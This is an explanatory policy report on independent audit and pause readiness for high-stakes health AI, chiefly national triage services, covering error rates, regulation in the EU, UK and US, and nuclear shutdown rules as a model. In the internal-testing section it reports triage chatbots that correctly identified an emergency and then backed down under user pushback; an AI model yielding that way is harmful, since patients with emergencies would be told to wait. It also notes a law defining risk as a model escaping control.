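# Independent audit and pause readiness for high-stakes AI systems

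## What the systems are, and what audit and pause readiness mean

An independent audit of an AI system is an examination against stated criteria by a body that has no stake in the result and can see evidence that is not public, such as logs, test results and release records. A pause is a temporary halt to some or all use of a running system, with conditions for restart. An organisation has pause readiness when it has decided in advance what would make it pause, who would decide, how the halt would work, what would do the system's work in the meantime and what conditions must be met before restart. It must also have rehearsed all of this.

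Independent audit and pause readiness matter most for high-stakes AI systems, in which a single fault could harm many people at once or disable an essential service. The developer builds and updates the system, and the operator, often a health authority, runs it in its own service. National medical triage is a useful example because its errors are fairly easy to define, it handles many cases, and health services are now introducing AI into it.

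### Triage and its two errors

Triage means sorting patients by urgency, so that clinicians first treat those who cannot wait. Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I for the most critically ill to level V for the least. A nurse chooses the level using the patient's vital signs and clinical judgement. Online triage has less information to use, since nobody examines the patient, and it usually directs them to the emergency department, a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacy or self-care.

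Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which delays care and, at worst, misses an emergency. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which uses up capacity that others need. Reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, a service that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would miss few heart attacks but would fill its emergency departments.

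Human triage is often inaccurate. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. It estimated that nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Among critically ill patients, triage failed to identify about a third (sensitivity was 66%). This was a strict standard, because Sax and colleagues judged each rating by the treatment the patient went on to need, which the nurse could not know.

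### Systems now in use

In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, published in July 2026, NHS England promises an AI triage tool to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to everyone who uses the NHS App, the health service's patient app, by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care. At the 23,000-patient Sussex practice that ran the first trial, the number of people queuing by phone fell by 29%. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, or whether demand had moved from the telephone to online requests. The fall in phone queuing also doesn't show how often the tool misses emergencies. According to UKNIP's *Health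 Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*, clinicians review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. This review takes more staff time with every patient who joins.

Other products already have more users. In April, Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026) reported that Rapid Health's Smart Triage had gone live in the NHS App for over one million patients. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million daily users within weeks. Some users ask it whether they need emergency care.

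In hospitals, AI more often advises staff than patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic's widely used electronic record software, alerts clinicians to patients who may have sepsis. According to a summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026), nurses in an emergency department that adopted an AI triage aid identified patients in need of critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

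The evidence on emergency calls is thinner. The need is real: *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* puts the share of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests that go unrecognised during the first call at up to 25%. But Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found only 18 eligible studies since 2021. Eleven of them developed a model, and none of those eleven tested it on independent data from elsewhere. The two randomised trials showed no consistent improvement. (These are counts of research studies, and live systems may be more or less common than they suggest.)

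### Why scale changes the risk

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a national triage service uses an AI system that handles 50,000 contacts a day. One day the developer releases a faulty update.

| Invented national triage service | Before the update | After the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts a day | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Emergencies among them (4%) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of emergencies missed | 5% | 8% |
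| Missed emergencies a day | 100 | 160 |

Each day of delay in withdrawing the update results in 60 more missed emergencies, or 420 in a week. If a single clinician sees two emergencies a day and their miss rate rises by the same three percentage points, they miss one extra emergency about every 17 days. The miss rates of a thousand such clinicians would have to rise on the same day to cause as many extra misses as the update.

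The extra errors are also hard to see. Sixty contacts in 50,000 are 0.12% of the total, so overall accuracy would barely change, and in a country with a hundred emergency departments, each would see fewer than one extra case a day on average. Ordinary incident reporting may not help much. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) warns that it can miss consistent AI errors, partly because patients often do not know that a tool played a role in their care. The paper also warns that frequent software updates can change the risk.

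Human error is not perfectly independent either. Sax and colleagues found that under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals, which suggests that much of the problem is local. They also found a shared weak spot. The drug most often behind one large group of under-triaged visits was concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar, and over half of those patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. So people who use the same scale and have the same training can make the same mistakes. But they don't all change their practice overnight, as copies of a program do after an update.

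In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when one weakness disables many parts of a system at once. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) applies the idea to hospitals that share a vendor, with the Epic Sepsis Model as its main case. Every hospital that adopted the model inherited the same design and the same untested claims. When Wong and colleagues checked its first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, it scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the reported internal figures of 0.76 to 0.83. At the chosen threshold, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

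In the sepsis case, 1,030 of the 1,709 cases the model missed still received antibiotics in time, so staff were catching much of what the software did not. A patient at home whom an app has told to wait has no staff to catch the error. A 2026 study of the model's second version, across several centres, found better results overall but large differences between institutions. Shared software exposes many sites to risk at once but does not fail identically at each, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the next.

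*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* concludes that some clinical AI now counts as critical infrastructure because it is clinically consequential, central to operations, difficult to observe and coupled across many sites. A small local tool would not qualify. The argument is conceptual and rests on two American cases, neither of them a chatbot. The new institutions it proposes are untested and might burden smaller developers and hospitals. The case seems strongest where a service has come to depend on the system. NHS England says that patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways. The health service can switch the tool off while those routes have enough staff. If managers move the staff elsewhere, it is hard to dispute that the tool is infrastructure, because switching it off becomes a hazard.

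### What an audit is, and what it is not

Internal testing, the developer's or operator's own examination of the system, can find serious faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a method for testing triage chatbots through multi-turn conversations with simulated users, and reports its use on three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. Some of the chatbots correctly identified an emergency and then backed down. Single-question tests do not detect this behaviour, and it would have earned good satisfaction scores. The teams fixed the faults before release or, for chatbots already live, before wider use. The weakness of internal testing is that the organisation that stands to lose from a bad result also chooses the tests and decides what to disclose. Joyce and colleagues recommend that an oversight team share as few members as possible with the team that deploys the tool. That is sensible,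 but both teams still answer to the same management.

Certification is a statement by a certifying body that a product or management process met a standard when the body examined it. It gives a buyer some assurance about the version examined. In the invented service, a certificate from the month before the faulty update would provide no evidence about the system the day after the update. A conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, has a similar limit, and the developer sometimes carries it out alone.

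A regulator's inspectors check whether an organisation complies with the law. They have the legal power to demand documents, and the regulator can order a correction or a withdrawal within its statutory powers. How often they visit depends on the regulator's priorities and staffing.

An independent auditor asks more broadly whether the evidence supports the operator's claim that this version of the system is safe enough to run in this service, with these patients, including whether the operator would notice if it stopped being safe. The auditor usually has no power to order anything and depends on law or contract for access. Outside research is not quite an audit. In the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, Mount Sinai's researchers put 60 scenarios to it under 16 conditions each and compared the 960 answers with physicians' judgements. An auditor would also want the developer's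 logs, its record of updates and the outcomes of real patients.

### The five parts of pause readiness

- Triggers are measured values or events, fixed in advance, that require escalation or a pause. Escalation means passing a warning sign to someone with more authority, or moving the system to a more restricted mode.
- Authority means that a named person or body may order the pause and that everyone involved knows who it is.
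- Technical means are the controls that halt the system, restrict it or return it to an earlier version. They must also bring users to a safe state, in which they are protected from further harm. A patient halfway through describing chest pain cannot be left with a blank screen.
- The fallback is the people, rules or older software that provide the service during the pause, with enough capacity to do so.
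- Restart rules set out what evidence must exist, and who must accept it, before the system returns.

The health literature supports much of this list. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* calls for operators to define pause thresholds, rollback criteria and escalation pathways in advance, and to tie monitoring to authority. Joyce and colleagues want plans for pausing or retiring a tool in an emergency, and clarity about who is accountable for final safety decisions. They also report that health systems have no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when using clinical AI, so an operator with all five parts in place would be ahead of most.

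A small trial can use a simpler arrangement. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE in which clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in when a patient was at risk. None of the 98 conversations analyzed needed a safety stop, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 50,000 contacts a day, a 3% rate would mean 1,500 safety stops, and few services could have a clinician monitor every conversation to make them.

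### Why each requirement needs the other

Suppose an auditor of the invented service finds, ten days after the faulty update, that the miss rate has risen to 8%. By then the update has caused 600 additional missed emergencies. If nobody has the authority to act on the finding, or the telephone lines cannot handle the load, the audit changes nothing and the count keeps rising by 60 a day. Evidence can be slow to emerge when no channel exists for it. The sepsis study's data ended in October 2019, but its results did not appear until 2021. In the invented service, a one-year delay would mean about 21,900 additional missed emergencies.

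A pause without trustworthy evidence can also do harm. After the faulty update, the invented system still recognises 1,840 emergencies a day and misses 8%. If the fallback would miss a larger share, pausing the whole system would leave more emergencies unrecognised, and withdrawing only the update may be the better choice. Whoever decides needs to know both miss rates and that they measure what they appear to measure.

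The dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how difficult that is. Mount Sinai's researchers reported that it under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in their test. According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how the product works, because users normally add detail over several turns. The researchers answered that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the test scenarios did, so performance was unlikely to improve outside the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the 51.6% figure came from 33 wrong answers out of 64, on only four scenarios with 16 variants each.

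Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four scenarios, in their basic form, to six other AI models. Under-triage was 17% when the models had to follow the original answer format, 50% when they replied in free text, and 21% when they read a natural message but had to answer with one letter. In every free-text case counted as under-triage, the model had advised seeking care the same day, which the scoring placed one level below an emergency. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their result does not show that the product is safe. But it shows that changing how models are questioned and scored can shift the measured rate by about 30 percentage points, while the fault in the invented service is a rise of three points.

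An operator also cannot rely on the system to indicate when its answers are uncertain. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of the answers that carried a rating, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. The evidence for a pause has to come from outside the model, and an auditor should check how the operator gathers it before the first alarm. After an alarm, 60 emergencies a day would be missed while a disagreement about scoring was being settled.

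## Deciding which systems are covered and what the law requires

Independent audits, staffed fallbacks and pause rehearsals cost money, so a health service cannot demand them for every piece of software it buys and must pick out the few systems that warrant them. The law in the EU, the UK and the US is only partly helpful for this, because legal categories depend mostly on what a product is for and much less on how many people a single fault could affect.

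### A test for the strictest tier

Six facts about a system bear on the choice:

- People exposed: how many people a single version of the system serves in a day.
- Severity: the worst harm that a plausible wrong answer could cause if someone acted on it.
- Correlation of errors: whether one fault would affect all those people in the same way, or whether sites run different versions with different checks.
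- Speed of harm: whether people come to harm before the operator would normally notice.
- Reversibility: whether the operator can put the error right once it finds it.
- Availability of a substitute: whether other staff or software could take over the work today, with the capacity they have now.

The first five are used to make a rough estimate of the harm one fault could do before anyone stopped it. The estimate is the product of four numbers: the contacts a day, the share of contacts in which an error could cause death or permanent injury, the rise in the error rate that a bad update could plausibly cause, and the days the fault would run unnoticed. For the invented triage service, 50,000 × 4% × 3% × 7 days gives 420 additional missed emergencies. Some of those patients would seek help again and recover, so there would be fewer than 420 deaths and permanent injuries. The calculation also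 assumes that the fault reaches everyone. If the service ran a hundred separately updated copies of equal size and only one went wrong, there would be about four additional missed emergencies.

Suppose the health service puts a system in the strictest tier when this estimate exceeds ten. Ten is a policy choice, but any plausible threshold would put national triage in that tier. The choice matters more for small deployments. At the same invented rates, a pilot with 500 contacts a day would miss about four extra emergencies in a week, which is below the threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 1,200 contacts a day, so the operator has to repeat the test as use grows.

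Operators can easily understate two of the inputs. The first is the time needed to detect a fault. An operator can shrink the estimate to almost nothing by claiming that its monitoring would catch any fault within an hour, but an audit is meant partly to check whether that monitoring works. A regulator should therefore prescribe the same detection period, such as a week, for every operator. The second input, the plausible rise in the error rate, is harder to set because it is a guess until the first serious fault occurs. The differences researchers have found between versions and sites, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, are probably the best guide to its size.

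A system belongs in the strictest tier if losing it would disable an essential service, even if its answers are excellent. Having a good substitute doesn't justify a lower tier, because a substitute makes a pause easier but doesn't make a dangerous system less dangerous while it runs.

### Triage, scribes and bed planning

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A bed-planning tool predicts which patients will go home and suggests where to put new ones. The table compares typical products of both kinds with the invented triage service.

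| | National triage service (invented) | AI scribe | Hospital bed-planning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 50,000 contacts a day | Every patient whose clinician uses the product | Patients in one hospital |
| Severity | Missed emergency, possibly death | Usually a poor note; at worst a wrong dose or missing allergy | Usually delay or an unsuitable ward |
| Correlation | One update reaches everyone | One update reaches every user, but each clinician can check the note | Mostly confined to the hospital |
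| Speed | Minutes to hours | Often days or longer, when someone relies on the note | Hours to days, in view of ward staff |
| Reversibility | Often none | Usually good before anyone acts on the note | Usually good, since staff can move the patient |
| Substitute | Telephone lines and practices, if they have the staff | Typing | Bed managers |
| Tier | Strictest | Middle, provisionally | Ordinary |

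The scribe is the difficult case because its reach may rival that of national triage. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* puts reported use at around 40% of UK general practitioners. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, has opened an investigation into scribe use in hospitals. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, called scribes a good example of technology that is accelerating while its safety implications are "not fully understood".

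The scribe stays out of the strictest tier because the clinician was in the room and reads the note before signing it. Someone should check the assumption that clinicians read the notes. If busy clinicians sign them unread, a single bad update could drop allergies from thousands of records before anyone noticed. The tier should also depend on what the scribe does. If it starts to suggest diagnoses, or how soon a patient should be seen, that feature needs a separate test.

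The bed-planning tool is easier to assign to a tier, with two exceptions. If it ranks patients for the last intensive care bed, it is doing triage. If all the hospitals in a region come to depend on one product and lay off their bed managers, that product belongs in the strictest tier because they have no substitute for it.

### European Union

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. Its list of high-risk uses (Annex III, point 5(d)) includes systems that classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The Act exempts a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but a tool that decides how urgently a patient needs care would hardly qualify. AI scribes and ordinary bed-planning tools are not on the list.

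It is less clear whether an app that sends most users to a pharmacist and a few to an emergency department is an emergency triage system under point 5(d). The European Commission has consulted on draft guidelines for high-risk classification. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe replied that the draft left legal uncertainty about medical devices that combine fixed rules with AI, and asked whether the whole product counts as AI or only some components. The same uncertainty would apply to a triage product that asks scripted questions and passes the answers to a model.

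It is a common mistake to suppose that every high-risk system must pass an outside assessment. Article 43 of the Act sets the procedure for each category. It sends some biometric systems to a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include emergency triage, it prescribes internal control. The developer checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. The European Commission may extend outside assessment to these categories by a later act. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the main duties, and nothing in the European Commission's original proposal for it would have sent emergency triage to an outside assessor. (Developers should still check the consolidated text of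 the article.)

For the invented service, this means nobody outside the developer would need to examine the system before launch. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the developer carries that out too, and a routine update of a kind it had planned for would not count as substantial. The Act's other duties are useful, but none is an independent audit. The developer must monitor performance after launch and report serious incidents, the operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, and a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

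For medical AI, the requirement for an outside assessor usually comes from the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A triage tool that can miss a heart attack probably belongs in class IIb or III. All three classes require assessment by a notified body, which audits the manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and visits unannounced at least once every five years. A device that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the device assessment.

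Whether anyone outside the developer examines a triage system may depend on whether it counts as a medical device. Software that only ranks ambulance calls for dispatch might not count as one. Even where a notified body is involved, it examines the product and the company that makes it, but not whether a particular health authority has enough nurses to handle calls with the product switched off.

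After the Omnibus, the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A triage tool may fall into both categories, so its developer would be prudent to prepare for the earlier date. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave high-risk systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changed significantly. Device law applies in the meantime.

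### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI that has a medical purpose. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover such products from evaluation before sale to monitoring afterwards. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the MHRA's clarification that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. This exclusion fits the provisional middle tier reasonably well, though it leaves hospitals to work out the safeguards themselves.

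Classification is the weak point because developers of many AI products declare them Class I, the lowest-risk class, and can then register them without outside assessment. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found, according to HTN, that this leaves a limited understanding of the risks and that some of these products may need more than self-registration. ABHI, the trade body for British health technology companies, told the MHRA that enforcement for self-declared products had been "especially low-visibility". The complaint deserves some weight because a trade body has little reason to exaggerate how lax its members' regulator is.

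The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body without statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was his deputy. The Commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Commission grouped them into regulation over a product's life (1 to 23), responsibilities across the health system (24 to 34), and trust and transparency (35 to 44).

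Several of them bear directly on audit and pause readiness:

- Surveillance. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes continuous monitoring in real use in place of a single approval. Recommendation 18 calls for clear and, where appropriate, standard ways to report and share safety information. HTN adds that manufacturers would have processes for reporting degraded performance and emerging risks.
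- Escalation. According to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a response from the technology industry's trade body, the Commission wants surveillance that suits each product, "including escalation where performance degrades".
- Withdrawal. Eastern Eye reports a proposal that would allow the removal of products from regulatory approval if they stop working effectively. The Commission also wants financial penalties for manufacturers that break the rules.
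- Updates. Recommendation 6 would introduce predetermined change control plans, in which a developer states in advance what it may change and within what limits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses such plans.
- Staged authorisation. New models would start under close supervision and tight limits, like a learner driver with L-plates, and earn fuller authorisation from their record in use.
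- Contracts. Recommendation 28 asks manufacturers and healthcare providers to write down who is responsible for each risk control.

Staged authorisation fits the tiering test well because it keeps exposure small while evidence is limited. Change control plans make updates predictable, but the hypothetical faulty update could stay within a plan's limits and still raise the miss rate by three points. A plan helps only if it also requires a check after each change that can detect a rise of that size.

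Triage needs better reporting, but that won't be enough, since incident reports can miss consistent errors. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme already lets anyone report a suspected problem with a medicine or device. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, on the Commission's earlier call for evidence, notes that many clinicians do not know it covers AI-enabled devices. The official summary of the recommendations mentions neither an independent audit of the operator nor a fallback for when the regulator withdraws a product.

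The government responded quickly. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out first steps for each. Implementation will be UK-wide, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law, however, and several of the commitments are commitments to consult or explore. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists the timetable:

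| Step | Promised date |
|---|---|
| Draft guidance on change control plans | By December 2026 |
| Consultation on which software counts as a device, and in which class | By spring 2027 |
| Detailed plan with roles, deadlines and deliverables | By spring 2027 |
| Progress reports | Every year after that |

Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains that secondary legislation on definitions and classes will follow the consultation. On enforcement, it describes a commitment to explore additional powers. A separate Health Bill would let the government create a licensing regime. Arnold & Porter note that the MHRA might then assess devices itself instead of relying on private approved bodies. That could give British triage tools a more independent examiner than they have now, but the bill leaves the detail to later regulations.

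In the consultation, the MHRA proposes to judge a product's intended purpose by considering what it does, how its developer designed it and where people use it. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid regulation by labelling a chatbot that gives urgency advice as a wellness tool. The consultation also covers a possible exemption for certain software, which could help low-risk administrative products but, if loosely drafted, could also exempt some triage tools. The MHRA also plans guidance on general-purpose models inside regulated products, including how to document where a model came from and what depends on it. An auditor would need that record to find out whether a supplier had replaced the model used in a triage tool.

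Because legislation would follow a consultation in spring 2027, NHS England's triage tool, due in full by April 2028, could reach most of the country before the new classes take effect. As the buyer, NHS England could write audit access, escalation triggers and restart conditions into its contracts now, without waiting for Parliament. This would be broadly in line with Recommendation 28.

### United States

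Under American law, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. Since 2016 a federal statute has excluded some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, let them independently review the basis for its advice, and not analyse medical images or signals. A triage app for patients fails the first condition. An aid for triage nurses might qualify, but the FDA argued in its 2022 guidance that professionals cannot review a recommendation if they have no time to check it, and triage often leaves no time. Revised guidance in January 2026 loosened the policy for some software that gives a single recommendation. Because the exclusion depends partly on who reads the output, two triage products with similar error rates can be subject to quite different legal requirements.

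The FDA's oversight of medical devices after sale is limited. Coleman (2025) explains in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device in use. The FDA has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. Its former commissioner Robert Califf has said that the agency cannot oversee AI after sale without help from the private sector.

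The FDA has asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. In its reply, the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked for risk-based standards for evaluating devices after deployment. It wanted the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices*. A request for comments creates no duties, so for now the FDA relies mainly on its existing powers.

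The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates health records software separately. Its 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers of certified products to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, such as what training data the developer used and how it validated the tools. In December 2025 HHS proposed dropping these "model card" requirements in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. Even if these requirements remain, the health-IT rules do not require anyone independent to verify what vendors disclose. The rules also do not cover a triage app supplied separately from certified records software.

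State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, sound stricter but address other subjects. Illinois SB 315 is directed at frontier developers. In California, SB 813 as introduced would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 as introduced would create a register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. None of the three is about hospital triage, and a hospital does not become a frontier developer by buying a product that contains a frontier model.

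California's SB 53, signed in 2025, shows how wide the gap is. It identifies frontier developers by the computing power they use in training. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The faulty update in the invented example causes 60 additional missed emergencies on its first day, but a missed heart attack is not one of these kinds of incident. At most, the law would give a hospital's auditor some published safety information about the model on which the triage tool is built.

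A federal proposal comes closer to requiring audits. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a plan from Senator Maria Cantwell that would bar developers from releasing covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met the applicable standards. The plan also calls for human review of consequential decisions and singles out AI that helps insurers decide whether to approve care. It is not law. Its standards would address systems that could cause catastrophic harm, so whether they covered a triage tool would depend on how Congress defined catastrophic harm.

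No federal statute specifically requires an American hospital to commission an independent audit of its triage system, so most of the pressure to do so comes from voluntary standards. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* cites September 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance's seven elements include ongoing quality monitoring and bias assessment. In a December 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, 84% of responding healthcare organisations had an AI governance committee, but these committees are internal.

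### The dispute over proportionality

Those who want stricter duties argue that AI products change after approval. "As new data gets fed in, they learn, they adapt, they drift," the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told the BBC, as Eastern Eye reported. This is slightly imprecise, because many medical AI products change only when the developer updates them, but their accuracy can still fall as patients, equipment and working practices change. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who chaired the Commission's technology group, concluded that "we can't rely on a single point of approval". Both remarks support continuous oversight but do not settle who should provide it.

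HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and that 65% wanted more done on surveillance after sale. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure general opinion. Some of the industry also wants firmer enforcement. ABHI wrote that "without credible, risk-proportionate enforcement, regulation loses its levelling function," meaning that careful companies lose out to careless ones.

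The argument against heavy duties is that they delay useful tools and repeat what device law already requires. techUK complained of "over-classification of AI as 'medical device'" and asked for "a low-risk fast track and a higher-risk full route". It also warned that "fragmented liability fosters a pervasive fear environment". Two-thirds of the industry respondents to the call for evidence said that the current framework restricts innovation. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but they may still be right. In the US, ArentFox Schiff argues that regulating a product over its whole life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. If that is right, it also affects safety, because with fewer suppliers, more hospitals would share the same fault.

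The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since nearly everyone quoted here accepts that duties should rise with risk. There is sharper disagreement over whether the regulator should need a specific concern before it examines a system. Coleman proposes to scrutinise only those devices "for which there are objective concerns regarding the device's output consistency". This seems a sensible use of scarce inspectors for most products, but it would work badly for national triage. The hypothetical fault alters the outcome of 0.12% of contacts, so it might not raise an objective concern until somebody looked for it.

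The objection about duplication is partly right. A notified body and an independent auditor would both want the developer's test results and change records, and a company should not have to prepare them twice. techUK's call for "reusability of assurance" suggests a remedy. The auditor could rely on a recent device assessment for whatever it covered and concentrate on how the operator runs the system, which device law hardly addresses. This work will fall on health services as well as companies. Jennifer Dixon, the chief executive of the Health Foundation, a health charity, said in the MHRA announcement that "the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity".

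Delaying a better AI system can cause harm. The invented service handles 2,000 emergencies a day. If its AI system misses one percentage point fewer of them than the route it replaces, each day of delay means 20 more missed emergencies. A 30-day delay means 600, as many as the faulty update would cause in ten days. An audit that took a year to approve a better system could therefore do more harm than the fault it was meant to prevent. But this calculation depends on knowing that the system is better, which NHS England has yet to show for its own tool.

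Staged authorisation eases much of the conflict. A developer could begin with a few hundred contacts a day under ordinary device rules and close supervision, and the strictest duties would apply only as volume approached the threshold. The audit could run during this early stage, when delay would do the least harm and an undetected fault would affect few people. The arrangement would fail if the health service expanded on schedule regardless of what the audit found.

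## How other safety-critical industries audit and stop their systems

Laws in Europe, Britain and the United States largely do not specify who should check that a health service can run a triage system safely, or manage without it. Nuclear plants, airlines, chemical plants and stock markets have dealt with similar problems for decades. A fault in any of them can do great harm quickly, and their rules settle who inspects, what forces a halt and when operation may resume. Most of these rules followed an accident, and some have since failed.

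### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors inside nuclear plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC's background note on the programme. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Plant employees can bring safety concerns to them. Inspectors may stay at one plant for at most seven years, and the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff. Plants pay for the inspectors indirectly, through the fees that fund most of the NRC's budget, but a plant cannot replace an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

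The rules for stopping a reactor are part of its licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* rule, a licence includes safety limits on important quantities, such as the pressure of the cooling water. Automatic devices must act before the reactor reaches a limit. If the reactor exceeds one anyway, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licence also includes limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment and performance needed to run safely. If the plant falls below that minimum, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the licence permits, usually within a fixed time.

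One plant's licence, published by the NRC, limits how long the reactor can run when its diesel generators, which power safety equipment if the electricity grid fails, are out of service. If two of the required generators are out, the operator has one hour to confirm that the grid connections work and two hours to repair a generator. Otherwise the reactor must be in hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped, within the next six hours and in cold shutdown within another 30. Repairing one generator does not reset the time limit for the other, which still runs from when that generator first failed. This prevents a plant from running indefinitely on a series of partial repairs.

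Shutting down immediately, instead of allowing two hours, carries its own risk. Disconnecting a large power station can destabilise the grid, and the plant could then lose its outside electricity while its generators are not working. According to an NRC explanation of the same kind of limit, the intent is to avoid that risk while keeping the period of weakened protection short. The time allowed varies with the fault. Another NRC document allows one hour for a failed seal inside the containment building.

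NRC's *Issue 59* compares the risks of shutting down a reactor that has lost part of its emergency cooling with those of keeping it running. Shutting down might disturb the feedwater, which carries heat away in normal operation, and the reactor would then need the weakened emergency system. If the reactor keeps running, the feedwater might fail by chance before the repair is complete. In the plant data the NRC used, feedwater failed 39 times in 66 plant-years, or a chance of about 1.1% in any week. Other things being equal, shutting down would be riskier than running for another week if it had more than a 1.1% chance of disturbing the feedwater.

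The US is reducing its oversight of nuclear plants. In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that NRC (2026) estimates will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance and the small number of findings in several areas as reasons for the cut. Plants will also take over leading their security drills by 2028, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

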